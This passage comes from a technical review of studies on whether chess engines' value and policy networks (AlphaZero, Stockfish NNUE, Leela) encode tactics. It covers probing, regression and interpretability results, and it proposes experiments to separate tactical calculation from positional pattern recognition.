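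Probe accuracy is also an uncertain guide to what a network uses. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson and Björnsson trained versions of Stockfish's network on data from which they had removed one concept at a time, such as having a bishop pair when the opponent does not, and measured how much playing strength each version lost. They concluded that linear probe accuracy is a "somewhat unreliable" sign of a concept's importance.

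McGrath and colleagues also tested for mate threats, meaning positions where the opponent could give checkmate in one move if it were the opponent's turn. Unlike accuracy for Stockfish's threats term, accuracy for mate threats rose throughout the network. In the preprint, they took this as evidence of at least one move of look-ahead, but in the journal article they write more cautiously that the network "arguably" encodes some one-step planning. A network might also recognise common mating patterns without representing the mating move.

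Accuracy for threats and captures rises gradually over the first few blocks, partly because each convolution combines information only from neighbouring squares. The network therefore needs several layers to connect a bishop with a queen on the far side of the board. McGrath and colleagues also found a pattern of activations in the third block that appears to count how many enemy pieces can move to each square. They note that such a count would help in working out exchanges.

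### The twelve queen captures

McGrath and colleagues then examined the largest errors of one probe, which predicted Stockfish's total score from block 10 of the fully trained network. They selected the test positions with squared errors beyond the 99.95th percentile, or about 15 of 30,000. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

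The queen exchange in the earlier example is a position of this kind, with a static score of −900 and a quiescence score of +20. A probe that predicts a score well above −900 there is wrong about the static score but closer to the search-backed one. According to the paper's preprint, White could often take the queen without an exchange, whereas in the journal version the captures are recaptures within an exchange. A quiescence search would find either kind of capture.

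To explain this, McGrath and colleagues hypothesize in the journal article that the two engines' evaluations serve different purposes. Stockfish extends its search until an exchange is over, so its static evaluation doesn't need to include the outcome. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to evaluate the position as it stands. The article describes AlphaZero's simulations as running to a fixed depth, but in the original design each simulation stops at the first position that is new to the tree. The argument works either way, because a new position can also occur mid-exchange.

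A less interesting explanation is that regressions tend to predict extreme values as less extreme than they are. White is a queen down in many of these positions, so the static score is very low, and a less extreme prediction would be too favourable to White even if the network had no information about captures. McGrath and colleagues give some evidence against this. On a map that places positions with similar activations close together, the outliers formed clusters, while many other clusters of positions with extreme scores contained none. They also report that this was the first combination of score, block and training step they tried, and that they did not adjust the cutoff.

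They did not directly test whether the network's activations reflect the outcome of exchanges. If the activations do, the same probe should predict a quiescence score better than it predicts the static score. This test would need only one more engine score for each position and no new data from the network.

The 12 positions are good evidence that static scores and the network's activations can differ because of a pending capture. However, little can be inferred from them about the size or composition of the whole gap, because the researchers selected them for their large errors and the queen is the most valuable piece. A pawn that White can take for nothing changes the score by about 100 centipawns, which is probably too little to ever reach the cutoff. Most positional knowledge is also worth less than a queen, so a list of the largest errors would contain mostly tactics even if tactics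 accounted for little of the total.

The extreme cases might contribute little to the probe's total squared error. As a rough illustration, if the typical error is one pawn and the 15 largest errors are nine pawns each, those 15 squared errors add up to 1,215, compared with about 30,000 for all the other positions. Removing them would reduce the total by only about 4%. McGrath and colleagues think the case is probably exceptional and that many of the other errors are simple failures of the regression.

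The outliers also come from a probe of block 10 rather than from the value head. The final value probably reflects that White can take a queen, but nobody has reported the values for these positions. Captures are also the easiest part of tactics, and the 12 cases provide no evidence on forks that begin with a quiet move or on long sacrifices.

### Predicting the value from static terms

The other regression has the right target. McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's value from handcrafted terms φᵢ with the formula

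v̂ = tanh(b + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …),

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. On AlphaZero's scale, the Lichess conversion is tanh(0.00184 × centipawns), so both use the same kind of curve. They again fitted the weights on 100,000 positions and used 30,000 for testing.

The regression minimised the average absolute error, |v̂ − v|, because squared error systematically produced piece weights that were too low. Absolute error also reduces the influence of positions that static terms predict badly. An error of 0.8 counts four times as much as an error of 0.2, instead of sixteen times as much with squared error. Positions with large search corrections therefore affect the weights less than in the least-squares fits described earlier.

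In one version, the predictors were the differences between the two sides in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The researchers used only positions in which at least one of these differences was not zero. After 128,000 training steps, the weights had moved close to the values that chess books give the pieces.

The other version used six of Stockfish 8's twelve terms: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. The researchers divided each term by its standard deviation, so each weight shows the effect of a typical difference in that term. They repeated the regression for networks from different stages of training. According to the preprint, material gained weight first, at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000 steps. Space had a comparatively low weight, and imbalance contributed almost nothing.

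For the journal article, McGrath and colleagues added confidence intervals based on three training runs, which changed some of the estimates of when in training each term began to matter. Material and space were the first terms whose weights differed clearly from zero, at 2,000 steps. The weights of king safety, threats and mobility differed clearly from zero only after 8,000 steps and became substantial from 32,000.

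Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who co-wrote the paper, described a similar order before he saw the quantitative results. He studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the version from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 mainly because it understood material, and the next version beat that one mainly because it understood king safety. He found the version from 128,000 steps much better at judging which attacks would succeed. All these versions searched as they played, so his comments apply to the network and the search together.

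McGrath and colleagues also tested Kramnik's impression that AlphaZero learns tactics before positional play. The version from 64,000 training steps was an estimated 365 Elo points stronger than the one from 32,000 in games that began with tactical openings, and 343 points stronger in games that began with quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, the gains were 152 points with tactical openings and 123 with quiet ones. The researchers call these results circumstantial evidence. The differences between the two types of opening are small, and quiet openings can lead to tactical positions later in the game.

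Linear probes recover the threats and imbalance terms poorly from the later blocks, yet threats help to predict the value, while imbalance hardly does. A term can therefore still matter to the output after probe accuracy for it falls. The weight on threats is the only hint of tactics in this regression.

Neither the preprint nor the main text of the journal article gives an R² or a test error for the regression, so it does not measure the gap. The weights cannot replace these figures, because two networks can have the same weights and very different R² values. Suppose two networks both respond linearly to material with a weight of 0.5, and material has a variance of 1. Material then contributes 0.25 to the variance of each network's value. If everything else contributes 0.05 in one network and 0.75 in the other, R² is 0.83 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

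Even a published R² would have exaggerated the gap, because the six predictors leave out Stockfish's terms for pawn structure, passed pawns and the placement of individual pieces. The residual would therefore contain much that the full static evaluation explains. The piece-count version also omits every position in which both sides have the same pieces.

### Stockfish's network and its handcrafted terms

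Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, did report a measure of fit, but for a different kind of network. They studied Stockfish 14.1, which has both an NNUE network and the classical evaluation. They took 100,000 random positions from a dataset Leela had generated and computed both static evaluations for each. They then used ordinary linear regression to predict each evaluation from the 13 classical terms.

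The terms explained less than half the variation in NNUE's scores. Pálsson's reprint of the paper gives the exact figures, an R² of 0.497 for NNUE and 0.999 for the classical evaluation. The second figure is a useful check because the classical evaluation is almost exactly the sum of these terms.

The paper also contains a second set of numbers that does not agree with 0.497. These are Shapley values, which divide R² among the terms. A term's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to R² over all possible orders of adding the terms, so the values should add up to the R² of the full regression.

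| Term | NNUE | Classical |
|---|---:|---:|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Six other terms | 0.009 | 0.026 |
| Sum | 0.749 | 1.000 |

The classical values add up to 1, as they should, but the NNUE values add up to about 0.75 instead of 0.5. Pálsson and Björnsson do not explain the difference. The two calculations may have used different samples or settings. Until someone repeats them, the unexplained share could be about a half or about a quarter. Either figure depends heavily on lopsided positions, because the regression used engine scores without converting them to expected results.

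The origin of the unexplained part is also unclear. *Chess AI* (2021) describes the network in Stockfish 12 as a kind of "search depth multiplier", because it learned to predict the classical evaluation after a search of moderate depth. By version 14 the developers were also training on Leela's evaluations, so some of the gap in version 14.1 may be positional knowledge from Leela. If version 14.1 had been trained only to predict the classical evaluation after a search, most of the gap would come from what search adds and from the network's own errors.

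Pálsson and Björnsson inspected by hand positions in which the two evaluations gave a clear advantage to opposite sides. The disagreements mainly involved threats that take several moves to carry out, such as forks, mating attacks and pawn promotions. In one example, White can play Nf6, which gives check and attacks a rook. NNUE's static score already favoured White, while the classical score did not. The move captures nothing, so the example fits the earlier expectation that a network can learn some quiet tactics even if its developers filter out positions where the best move is a capture.

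King safety produced a different kind of disagreement. The classical evaluation often overestimated the danger when a queen or rook could immediately attack the king, and NNUE was more realistic. A search might correct this error too, by showing that the attack fails, or the handcrafted term might be badly designed. The authors did not search the positions, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right. They also don't report how many disagreements were tactical. Positions where two evaluations favour opposite sides are as unrepresentative as the 12 queen captures.

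McGrath and colleagues linked the look-ahead in AlphaZero's network to policy training, which teaches the network to predict the moves that a search favours. NNUE has no policy output but still recognises forks and promotion threats, so Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that a network can learn such tactics from evaluations alone.

### The missing search-backed regressions

Searches for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that predicts a value network's output from static, quiescence and deeper search scores that all use the same handcrafted terms, though they may have missed one. The studies of AlphaZero and Stockfish above use only static terms, so the share of the residual that search removes remains unmeasured.

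Recent research on value networks has mostly addressed other questions. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes a search for chess concepts in AlphaZero that people do not already have. Such concepts could make up part of the residual, but finding them does not show how large that part is.

Sandmann and colleagues come closer to this comparison by using Leela's value head to evaluate the positions that two different moves lead to. In 97% of the 8,648 puzzles in which the policy head overrode an inner layer's correct choice, the value head gave a higher winning probability after the correct move than after the move the policy chose. A one-ply search with the value head would therefore have corrected nearly all of these choices if it had considered only those two moves. But the comparison doesn't include the value head's evaluation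 of the original position or any handcrafted score.

McGrath and colleagues had AlphaZero's values, Stockfish 8's terms and a large sample of positions from human games. They only needed to run Stockfish's search on the same positions to make the full comparison. Other researchers cannot add that step to the original data because McGrath and colleagues did not release AlphaZero's code, its weights or the activations they generated. The full comparison is possible with Leela's networks, which are public.

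## Why a shrinking residual is not proof of tactics

If someone runs the full comparison on Leela and the residual shrinks as the search deepens, that alone will not prove that tactics are the reason. The value network and the search both estimate how good a position is, and two good estimates of the same quantity tend to agree more closely as either one improves. The residual could therefore shrink because a deeper search is more accurate, whatever kind of error the static evaluation had been making.

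### Agreement through a common truth

Suppose each position has a true value T, with variance 1 over the sample. Let the network's value be v = T + n, where the error n has variance 0.25. Let each engine score be E = T + e, where e has variance 1.0 for the static score, 0.6 for quiescence search and 0.2 for a deep search. All the errors are independent, so the network's value and the engine score are correlated only through T.

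The covariance between v and any engine score is then 1, the variance of T, which gives

R² = 1 / [1.25 × (1 + error variance)].

The combined regression, which adds the search correction to the static score, gives the slope and the share of the static residual removed:

| Engine score | Error variance | R² on its own | Slope on the correction | Share removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Static | 1.0 | 0.40 | – | – |
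| Quiescence | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 30% |
| Deep search | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 48% |

The slope of 0.71 comes from weighting each source of information by one divided by its variance. The deep score gets 1/0.2 = 5, the static score gets 1, and the overall average gets 1 because T has a variance of 1. The deep score's share of the total is 5/7, or 0.71.

The model contains no captures, checks or threats, yet it produces an R² that rises at every rung, a large slope and a residual that falls by almost half. Replacing the deep search with a panel of grandmasters who judged each position at a glance, with the same error variance, would leave every number in the last row unchanged.

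The result doesn't depend on assuming that the errors are independent, which is unrealistic because every search on the ladder uses the same handcrafted terms. If the static error is instead the deep search's error plus a separate part with a variance of 0.8, both R² values stay the same, the slope rises to 0.83 and the share removed is 44%.

The regression gives the same slope whether the deep search mainly corrects tactical errors in the static evaluation, such as unfinished exchanges and missed forks, or positional ones, such as misjudged pawn structures and badly placed pieces. A network that avoids these errors reflects tactics in the first case, but in the second it reflects positional knowledge that the search reaches in a different way.

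Deeper search improves positional judgement. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a basic assumption of heuristic planning is that deeper searches better approximate the value of the starting position, and this assumption isn't limited to tactics. In twelve plies, a knight can reach a better square or a weak pawn can be captured. The correction history that Next Chess Move documents also suggests that part of the search correction depends on pawn structure.

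Chess960 starting positions show that search depth alone is little help in identifying the cause of a correction. Neither side can capture on the first move, so a quiescence search limited to captures returns the static score. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) reports that Stockfish 17.1, with NNUE, gave the three highest-scoring positions +5.89, +3.41 and +2.19 pawns at depth 10. By depth 15 the highest scores had fallen to about +1.16, and at depth 40 the leading positions were close to +0.79. The paper attributes such changes to "deeper tactical or strategic resources" and does not separate the two.

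### Separating forcing moves from quiet ones

The most direct response is to split the search correction by its cause. For each position, the analyst runs a second search that tries only captures, promotions and a limited number of checks, with every legal reply to a check. If F is its converted score, then

E_d − E₀ = (F − E₀) + (E_d − F).

The first part is what forcing moves contribute, and the second is what the full search adds. The regression fits a separate slope for each.

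This definition of "forcing" would miss the fork from the earlier examples, because the fork starts with a quiet knight move. To include such moves, the analyst can have the opponent pass after each quiet move, then run a quiescence search. In the fork, the score then jumps from +10 to +500 because White takes a rook. A quiet move that threatens to gain at least 100 centipawns by this test could also count as forcing.

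The split can change the conclusion. In the version of the model with overlapping errors, suppose forcing moves account for 0.2 of the 0.8 that the deep search corrects. Both parts then have a slope of 0.83, and together they remove 44% of the static residual. The forcing part removes only 7% of the residual if it enters the regression first, or 16% if it enters last. The network responds fully to tactics here, but most of the shrinkage is positional. The analyst should report the results for both orders, because neither order is more correct.

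Positional and tactical advantages also go together in real games because well-placed pieces create more combinations, so the forcing part of the correction may partly reflect a good position. A single slope can also hide differences between kinds of tactic. Sandmann and colleagues found a sacrifice in 57% of the puzzles in which Leela's policy head discarded a solution from an earlier layer, compared with 26% of the puzzles it solved. Their easily reused definition is that a line contains a sacrifice if the player's material balance falls below its starting level at any point. The value head may also respond less to sacrifices than to simple winning captures, so the two should have separate slopes.

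### Removing the threats term

A static evaluation must summarize in one number some of what a search would find (*Research Re*, 2024). Stockfish's threats term does this for attacks on pieces. Removing the term shows whether search can supply the same information.

The analyst sets the term's weights to zero and recalculates every rung. If the network's value reflects the tactics that this term approximates, the static regression should get worse. The search-backed regressions should change little, because the search tries the captures anyway.

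This result alone would not rule out the common-truth explanation, which can produce the same pattern. In that model, removing a useful term might raise the static evaluation's error variance from 1.0 to 1.2 and leave the deep search's at 0.2. The static R² would then fall from 0.40 to 0.36, while the deep R² would stay at 0.67.

As a control, the analyst can remove a term other than threats, such as space, and scale the change so that the static R² falls by the same amount. If quiescence search and the next few plies make up for the missing threats but not for the missing space, they are probably supplying tactical information. If they make up for both equally well, the search is probably just a better estimate.

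The developers tuned Stockfish's weights together, so removing one term leaves the others badly adjusted. The king safety term still gives credit for possible checks. The test therefore measures what the threats term adds to this evaluation, and the static score could contain more tactical information than that.

### Patterns that stand in for calculation

Even if forcing moves explain most of the shrinkage, the network may not be calculating anything, as the Greek gift example showed. A rule that raises the value whenever the opponent's queen is attacked and undefended would agree with a quiescence search in nearly every such position. The rule is wrong when the attacking piece is pinned, but the network can learn that exception as another pattern.

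Agreement alone does not show how a network reaches its answers. According to *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026), a table with one exact-match row for each position in a finite set is already a feed-forward network, and the study includes one built this way for two chess endgames. In the extreme case, a table of true values would agree perfectly with a perfect search without examining any moves. Nobody could build such a table for all of chess, but a large network could combine partial memorisation with patterns that cover many positions.

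A more realistic example comes from the online discussion *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?* White sacrifices a knight on g6 with check, a pawn takes it, and a rook gives mate on the h-file. A network might first learn that the sacrifice is often good when Black's king is on h8, White controls g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. It could then learn that the sacrifice fails if a black bishop on d2 can block the check on h6, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. With enough such conditions, it would give the same output as a network that played through the moves internally.

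In the same discussion, Erik Jenner, a researcher who has studied Leela's network, replies that there is no sharp boundary between patterns and calculation. A network could learn the pattern for exact squares, for the mirror image, for any rook mate along a file, or for blocked attacks in general. Jenner guesses that Leela is somewhere in the middle of this range. The critic answers that calculation should still work on combinations unlike any in training, while patterns should not. An experiment can measure this difference.

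### Pairs of nearly identical positions

One way to measure it is to change a position so that a tactic stops working while almost everything else stays the same. In the knight sacrifice, for example, placing the black bishop on d2, where it can stop the mate, instead of a3, where it can't, would change the static terms only slightly but sharply lower the search score.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to generate such pairs automatically. The method starts with a puzzle and produces a few hundred variants, each with one pawn added, one pawn removed or one other piece moved to an empty square. After discarding illegal positions, it keeps variants in which Leela gives the original best move a probability below 10%, but a much smaller network with 390,000 parameters gives that move nearly the same probability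 as before. It also discards variants that greatly raise the Leela value head's evaluation of the position. From the rest, it chooses the variant that changes the small network's move probabilities least.

Jenner and colleagues needed these pairs for interventions on Leela's activations. To compare values, the analyst should select pairs with the engine alone, because choosing them by Leela's output would partly guarantee that Leela responds. A suitable rule might require the static score to change by less than 0.02 and the deep search score by at least 0.3. The measure is then

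response = average change in v / average change in E_d.

If the search score falls from 1.00 to 0.45 and the network's value falls from 0.80 to 0.69, the response is 0.11/0.55, or 0.2. General positional knowledge can explain little of this response because the two positions are so alike. The test therefore gives direct evidence about whether the network's output reflects tactics.

The analyst should check each pair with a deeper search than the one that selected it. Selecting for large changes also picks up positions where the first search was wrong, and the network would then appear not to respond to a tactic that doesn't exist. Moving a piece can also matter for positional reasons that the handcrafted terms don't capture.

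Leela's input normally includes earlier positions, which no longer fit once a piece has moved. Jenner and colleagues tried filling the history with zeros, copies of the current position, and invented earlier positions. Leela's output usually changed little, but sometimes it changed a lot for unclear reasons. They therefore trained the network further until it behaved the same with and without a history, and it kept its playing strength.

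A network that has learned all the right exceptions would pass the pair test without calculating. Sorting the pairs by how often the refutation occurs in training games would make the test harder for such a network. A network that relies on patterns should respond more weakly to rare refutations, even when the line is short, whereas the length of the line should matter more than its rarity for a network that calculates. Rare refutations may be harder to calculate, so the comparison between common and rare ones should use lines of equal length and similar complexity.

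The critic in the discussion proposes training a network to predict both the best move and whether a position contains a forced mate, with one tactical motif removed from the mate examples but kept in the move examples. A network that can follow its own predicted moves and judge the final position should still predict the mate, while one that relies on a learned link between the motif and mate should fail. Jenner expects a narrow motif to carry over even without calculation, but is less sure about a broad one, such as all back-rank mates. The result would also depend on how much computation the two outputs share. Both factors weaken success as evidence of calculation, and the experiment requires training a new network.

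### When poor leaves hide tactics

The network may reflect tactics even if the residual does not shrink. A search can find the right moves and still return a bad score if the handcrafted terms misjudge the position at the end of the line.

Guid and Bratko give an example in a 2012 paper on fortresses. White can take Black's queen with a knight, and all the leading programs of the time did so. After 1.Nxb6 cxb6 2.h4 gxh4 3.Qd2 h3 4.gxh3 h4, White is far ahead on material but cannot break through. A value network that recognised the draw would disagree with a search that uses a handcrafted evaluation at its leaves, even if both reflected the same tactics leading to the fortress.

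Poor leaf evaluations can also remove the variation that a regression needs. Guid and Bratko describe an endgame in which a program searching to depth 4 or more gave every winning position the same score, 4.92 pawns. Those scores can't explain any differences in the network's values among the winning positions, however accurate those values are.

Using NNUE to score the leaves would not settle the question, because closer agreement with Leela could come from NNUE's training on Leela's scores. The pair test is more useful because it can cancel errors in the leaf scores. If those scores are 0.2 too high for White in both positions of a pair, subtracting one position's score from the other's removes the error. The error doesn't cancel if the tactic leads to a very different kind of position, such as a fortress.

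### Shared errors in solved endgames

In endgames with few pieces, tablebases give the true result, so an analyst can measure the errors of the network and the search directly. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, that overlap cannot come from both being close to the true result.

The analyst chooses an endgame, switches off the engine's tablebase access, records v and every score on the ladder, and then examines won, drawn and lost positions separately. Within each group the true value is constant, so the common-truth model predicts no correlation between v and the search score. Combining the groups would create a misleading correlation between the errors, because both estimates tend to be too low in won positions, where the true value is 1, and too high in lost ones, where it is 0.

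In the original model, suppose the errors of the network and the deep search have a covariance of 0.1, a correlation of 0.45. The R² between v and the deep score then rises from 0.67 to 0.81. It would also be 0.81 if the errors were independent and the network's error variance were 0.03 instead of 0.25. An analyst therefore needs the true values to tell a network that shares the search's errors from one that is more accurate.

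Shared errors would be strong evidence of similar computation if they remained after controlling for material, the static score and the distance to mate. Long wins are hard for almost any method, and Leela's value head predicts the results of imperfect self-play, so it should give difficult wins a lower value. The practical difficulty of winning could therefore be another common cause of the shared errors.

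The network could have amortized tactics even if it shared no errors with the search. A network that judged every tactic correctly would have no errors to share. A less accurate one could judge most tactics correctly but misjudge unfamiliar patterns, while the search misjudges lines longer than its depth.

The true values must also be independent of what the network learned. In the forum thread *Leela endgame training?*, Dietrich Kappe describes Ender, a network trained only on endgames with the help of six-piece tablebases, so its agreement with the tablebases could come directly from its training. Kappe also says that varying the half-move clock, which counts towards the fifty-move draw rule, in 10% of the starting positions lowered the evaluations of drawn endgames from about 2.5 to 0.2. The clock should therefore have the same value throughout the test. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming*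 is more careful about independence than most work. It computes its own solution to each endgame, sharing no code or data with the network, and checks the results against outside sources.

### What raw Leela networks get wrong

Haque (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared Leela's moves with tablebases in endgames of three to five pieces. A mistake was any move that turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Every test position had legal moves leading to at least two different results. The stronger of the two networks tested made these mistakes:

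| Simulations | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None, policy only | 0.009% | 0.231% | 1.857% |
| 400 | 0% | 0.003% | 0.086% |
| 800 | 0% | 0.001% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 0% | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

The five-piece figures come from a 1% sample of one endgame (king, queen and rook against king and queen). Even there, the policy head chose a correct move more than 98% of the time without search.

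The distribution of the mistakes is more relevant to the pattern objection. Haque grouped positions by how many plies the win would take or, in drawn positions, by how long the opponent would need to punish the wrong move. The raw network made more mistakes in groups with few positions, even when the lines were short. A 400-simulation search removed most mistakes in short lines, and the remaining mistakes showed no link with group size. These results are what we would expect if the network had learned common patterns. But Haque counted positions in the tablebases, not in Leela's training games, so the evidence is indirect.

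Haque also reports individual values, on AlphaZero's scale from −1 to 1. In one queen endgame, the side to move could force mate within five plies. The policy head preferred a drawing move, but the value head gave 0.35 after the winning move and 0.01 after the drawing one. The value head ranked the moves correctly, although 0.35 is far from the true value of 1.

In a pawn endgame, each side had a king and one pawn, and White could win by advancing the pawn two squares. Both pawns promote, and on the fifteenth ply White's new queen checks Black's king and wins the queen behind it. Leela's value network gave 0.99 after that check but only about 0.23 for the original position, so its value reflected little of the tactic 15 plies in advance. Leela's search needed about 2,700 simulations to settle on the winning move.

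The same example shows that similar errors can have different causes. An eight-ply search along this line would also undervalue White's position, because it would stop too early, with material level. The network might make the same error because it had not learned the pattern.

A newer study, *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023), includes a rough comparison of positions with and without an immediate capture. It examines won positions in eight endgames where Black has only a king and a pawn. In all eight, Leela's policy made fewer mistakes when White was attacking the pawn than when the pawn was safe. With king and rook against king and pawn, the paper's figures imply an error rate of 0.14% when the pawn was under attack and 1.6% when it was safe. With an extra white queen, the rates were much closer, at 1.0% and 1.3%.

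This agrees with the expectation that networks handle immediate captures better than longer play, but it could also mean that positions with an attacked pawn are easier to win in several ways. The network in this study was weaker than Haque's. With king and queen on each side, it made mistakes in 0.96% of positions, compared with 0.15% for Haque's. Sadmine and colleagues set both engines to a rating of 2850 to make the comparison fair, which probably explains much of the difference.

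The paper's results for Stockfish are harder to use. With king, queen and rook against king and pawn, 87% of Stockfish's mistakes came when the pawn was under attack, as might happen if its network, NNUE, leaves captures to the search. But in six of the other seven endgames, it made fewer mistakes when the pawn was under attack. NNUE also has no policy output, and the paper does not explain how Stockfish chose its moves without searching.

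Both studies count wrong moves, and Haque leaves a systematic test of the value head to future work. Neither study tested a search with a handcrafted leaf evaluation on the same positions, so they don't show whether such a search makes the same errors as the network.

### Reading the possible results

Several causes can make the residual shrink with depth along the same curve, and each pattern calls for a different follow-up. In the table, "quiet positions" are those where forcing moves contribute little to the search correction.

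| Result | Readings it allows | Most useful next test |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage at quiescence only | The network reflects exchanges but few longer tactics. Its value may depend on simple patterns, such as an undefended queen. Deeper searches may also add too little variation in this sample, or have poor leaves. | Compare pairs in which a short tactic starts with a quiet move. |
| Steady shrinkage with depth | The network reflects tactics of increasing length, or positional advantages that take many moves to appear. A common truth alone can also produce this curve. | Split the correction into forcing and quiet parts, then look for shared errors in solved endgames. |
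| Shrinkage only in quiet positions | Search is probably recovering positional knowledge that the network also has. The network may miss the tactics in other positions, or the handcrafted leaves may misjudge where those tactics lead. | Compare pairs in which moving one piece makes a tactic fail. |
| No shrinkage | The network may reflect few tactics beyond those in the static score. Poor leaves, a sample with few tactics or an error in the scores could also be responsible. | Check the search scores against tablebases, then run the pair test. |

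## What studies of network internals show about look-ahead

Regressions and pair tests can show that a network's value reflects a tactic, but not whether the value comes from stored patterns or from representing the tactic's moves. To tell these apart, researchers record the numbers inside the network, change some of them and see how the output changes. They have done this mainly with Leela, and found that it represents future moves in some tactical positions. They also found thousands of positions in which it represents the winning line but still estimates a low chance of winning.

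### Patching, ablation and probing

Activation patching copies some activations from one position's forward pass into another's. If the output changes a lot, those activations carried information that the output depends on. Ablation sets chosen activations or connections to zero to test whether the output depends on them. Probing, which McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero, shows only that information is present, while patching and ablation show whether the network uses it.

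Leela's newer networks suit these methods because each of the 64 squares has its own activations in every layer. Components called attention heads move information between squares. For each pair of squares, a head computes a number, called an attention entry, that sets how much information one square receives from the other, so each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries.

### Future moves inside the policy network

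Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead in positions where they most expected to find it. From about 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept some 22,500 that Leela solves and a much smaller network does not. They required Leela to give each of the player's moves in the solution a probability of at least 50%, and the smaller network to give each at most 10%. They also required the smaller network to give the opponent's reply a fairly high probability, so that there was essentially one line to represent.

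One of these puzzles is the knight sacrifice on g6 from the discussion of patterns, which ends with the rook giving mate on h4. The researchers took a nearly identical position in which the sacrifice fails and patched its activations into the original, one square and one layer at a time. In the middle layers, the most important square was h4, where the rook would land on the third ply.

The same pattern held across the dataset. The researchers measured effects in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct first move. Patching the third-ply square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the square they had altered and the one where the first move lands, averaged only 0.55.

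Attention head 12 in layer 12 often carries information from the third-ply square to the first-ply square. Setting the single attention entry that links these squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. The transfer is useful because the policy head scores each move using only its start and end squares. Information about h4 therefore has to reach one of the knight's two squares before it can affect the probability of the knight move.

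The network also uses information about what a piece could do after it arrives. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In longer puzzles, they blocked information flowing out of the third-ply square only in the heads for the piece that would land there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking it in the heads for other pieces had little effect.

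Finally, a probe predicted the best move two plies after the current one with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained network. The test used only puzzles that Leela solves and that have a single clear line, so accuracy would probably be lower in ordinary positions. This evidence is still stronger than that from AlphaZero's mate-threat probe, because the interventions show that Leela's choice of move depends on this information.

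### Longer lines and alternative moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh plies. Probe accuracy fell for moves further ahead. At the seventh ply, the player's fourth move, accuracy was low but still higher than with an untrained network.

How much a head matters depends heavily on the type of position. The head that Jenner and colleagues found matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed and the player then moves elsewhere, as in a typical sacrifice. When the first three moves land on three different squares, no single head has a large effect. Jenner and colleagues' head also matters more in lines that end in mate, while another head in layer 12 is more active in lines that don't. A regression with one slope for all tactics could therefore average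 over several mechanisms, even when the lines have the same length.

The opponent's moves are harder to find in the network than the player's own. Probes can decode them to some extent, but patching the squares where they land has little effect unless the player also moves there. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter. An ordinary search has to consider the opponent's best reply, so the evidence that the network does anything like minimax is weaker than the evidence that it represents the player's own next moves.

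Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the third-ply square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. This suggests that the network represents more than one line and that both affect its choice. Cruz says the experiments cannot establish whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. But the network seems to handle the third, fifth and seventh plies in similar ways, which fits a general mechanism better than a separate pattern for each length.

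### Tactical features and a missed mate

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, a larger Leela network, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They trained simplified replacements for its layers. These replacements break each component's computation into 16,384 features, of which only 30 are active on any square. They described some features in chess terms and tested the descriptions. In the table, precision is how often the description is true when the feature is active, and recall is how often the feature is active when the description is true.

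| Feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Opponent's knight on this square | 100% | 100% |
| Own pawn can capture a piece here | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Own queen or rook can give check here | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Opponent's queen threatens mate in one here | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| A check will cost the player a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Network's value is above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| Network's value is below −0.8 | 83.1% | 77.7% |

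The features for the queen's mate threat and the costly check appear in the first four of the 15 layers. The network can do little step-by-step calculation that early, so it probably recognises these threats as patterns. The low recall suggests that each feature covers only some versions of the tactic.

In one position, White can give mate with Qxh7, but BT4 gives that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. When Lin and colleagues altered a feature so that Black's rook appeared to defend h7, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. A player who calculated would also reject the move if h7 were defended. But removing White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate, raised the probability to 91.7%. Switching off the feature that detects this pawn had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gave too much weight to defence.

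Such misses are rare when the mate is short. BT4 solved 99.6% of mates in one, 97.0% in two, 89.0% in three, 77.6% in four and 70.7% in five. In the stricter test by Miłosz and colleagues, described earlier, the same network had similar solve rates up to mate in four, but a much lower rate for mates in exactly five.

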